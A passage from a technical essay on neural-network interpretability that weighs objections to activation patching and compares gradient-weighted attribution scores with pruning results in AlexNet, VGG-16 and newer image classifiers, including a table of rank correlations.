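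In the unmodified models, the detector flagged 0.0% of the successful patches that replaced the whole state at one text position. This suggests that such patches rarely force neurons to abnormal values, since the detector caught 80 to 94% of the planted cases of that kind. But it caught at most 2.6% of cases in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Such combinations are the main worry when patching mixes two runs, so the 0.0% doesn't settle the objection. The detector also flagged about 30% of the successes on a grammar task when Liu and Chen used a less standard intervention, searching one model for directions that changed its answer while excluding the most obvious ones.

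A second objection is that patching one unit at a time misses joint effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that even a single patch's effect depends on the states of the other components. They prove that this dependence grows with the distance between the original and patched activations and is negligible if the model is nearly affine between them. A contrast input similar to the original therefore helps reduce this dependence, although even a small change can cross a ReLU threshold.

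In the earlier example with the score ReLU(a − b − 0.5), restoring a and b separately changes the score by a total of +0.5, but restoring both together lowers it by 0.5. Researchers can address this objection by patching groups as well as single units and reporting any gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

Other units can also hide an effect by compensating, as described earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda say this compensation is usually partial, so a component with a large effect should remain visible, though it will look less important than it is. They also prefer patching to setting activations to zero or to their average, partly because patching tends to keep the model closer to its normal states.

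These objections limit what we can infer from a patching effect about the network's normal mechanism. But the score is meant to predict the result of the patch, so if patching gives a different number, the score is wrong, even if the patched state is unnatural.

### Evidence from ReLU image classifiers

No published study appears to compare activation patching in a ReLU classifier with gradient-weighted activation differences between a misclassified image and a similar, correctly classified one. Coppola and Lee intervened by swapping channels, but they reported no gradient scores to compare with the results.

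The nearest evidence comes from pruning. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* removed feature maps one at a time from AlexNet and VGG-16, ranked them by the absolute change in the loss, and compared this ranking with one based on gradient times activation. The table gives the rank correlations, where a random ranking scored 0.0.

| Network and photographs | Mean activation, within layers | Gradient × activation, within layers | Gradient × activation, across layers | Across layers, rescaled |
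|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, birds | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Within layers, scores that included the gradient agreed with direct intervention better than the mean activation did in every comparison. The results across layers were probably poor because the pruning score averages over the positions in a feature map instead of summing over them. The maps in VGG-16's first layer have 256 times as many positions as those in its last convolutional layers. Rescaling the scores in each layer largely solved the problem. A gradient-weighted difference summed over positions would not have this mismatch.

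For VGG-16 on birds, the correlation was 0.95 in the first layer, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the last convolutional layer. The high value in the first layer is surprising, because more ReLUs lie between early layers and the output. Averaging over many images may explain it, since a path that is blocked for one photograph can be open for another, but attributing a single misclassification involves no such averaging.

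Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, report higher rank correlations on newer networks, above 0.93 for a related score on ResNets and DenseNets trained on ImageNet. They again compared the scores with the effect of removal, and again averaged the scores over many images. Dhamdhere and colleagues' correlation of 0.92 on Inception is closer to the method here in one respect, because it concerned the predicted class's logit on individual photographs, but they also removed filters instead of restoring them to contrast values.

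Pruning experiments give mixed evidence on how much joint effects matter. Molchanov and colleagues tried removing every possible set of filters from the first layer of a small network, which had 16 filters. For small sets, the best choice was not much better than removing the least important filter one at a time and remeasuring after each removal. In VGG-16, however, the 2016 study found that individual improvements did not add up. Removing some feature maps alone lowered the loss, but removing such maps first gave worse accuracy than first removing the maps that changed the loss least in either direction.

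These correlations don't measure how accurate the scores would be with a real contrast input. Similar images usually produce smaller activation changes than deletion does, which should make the linear estimate more accurate. But the units that matter for the error may be those whose effects depend on a gate change, as with u3. Testing this directly would be practical, since patching every feature map in VGG-16 takes 4,224 forward passes for each pair of images.
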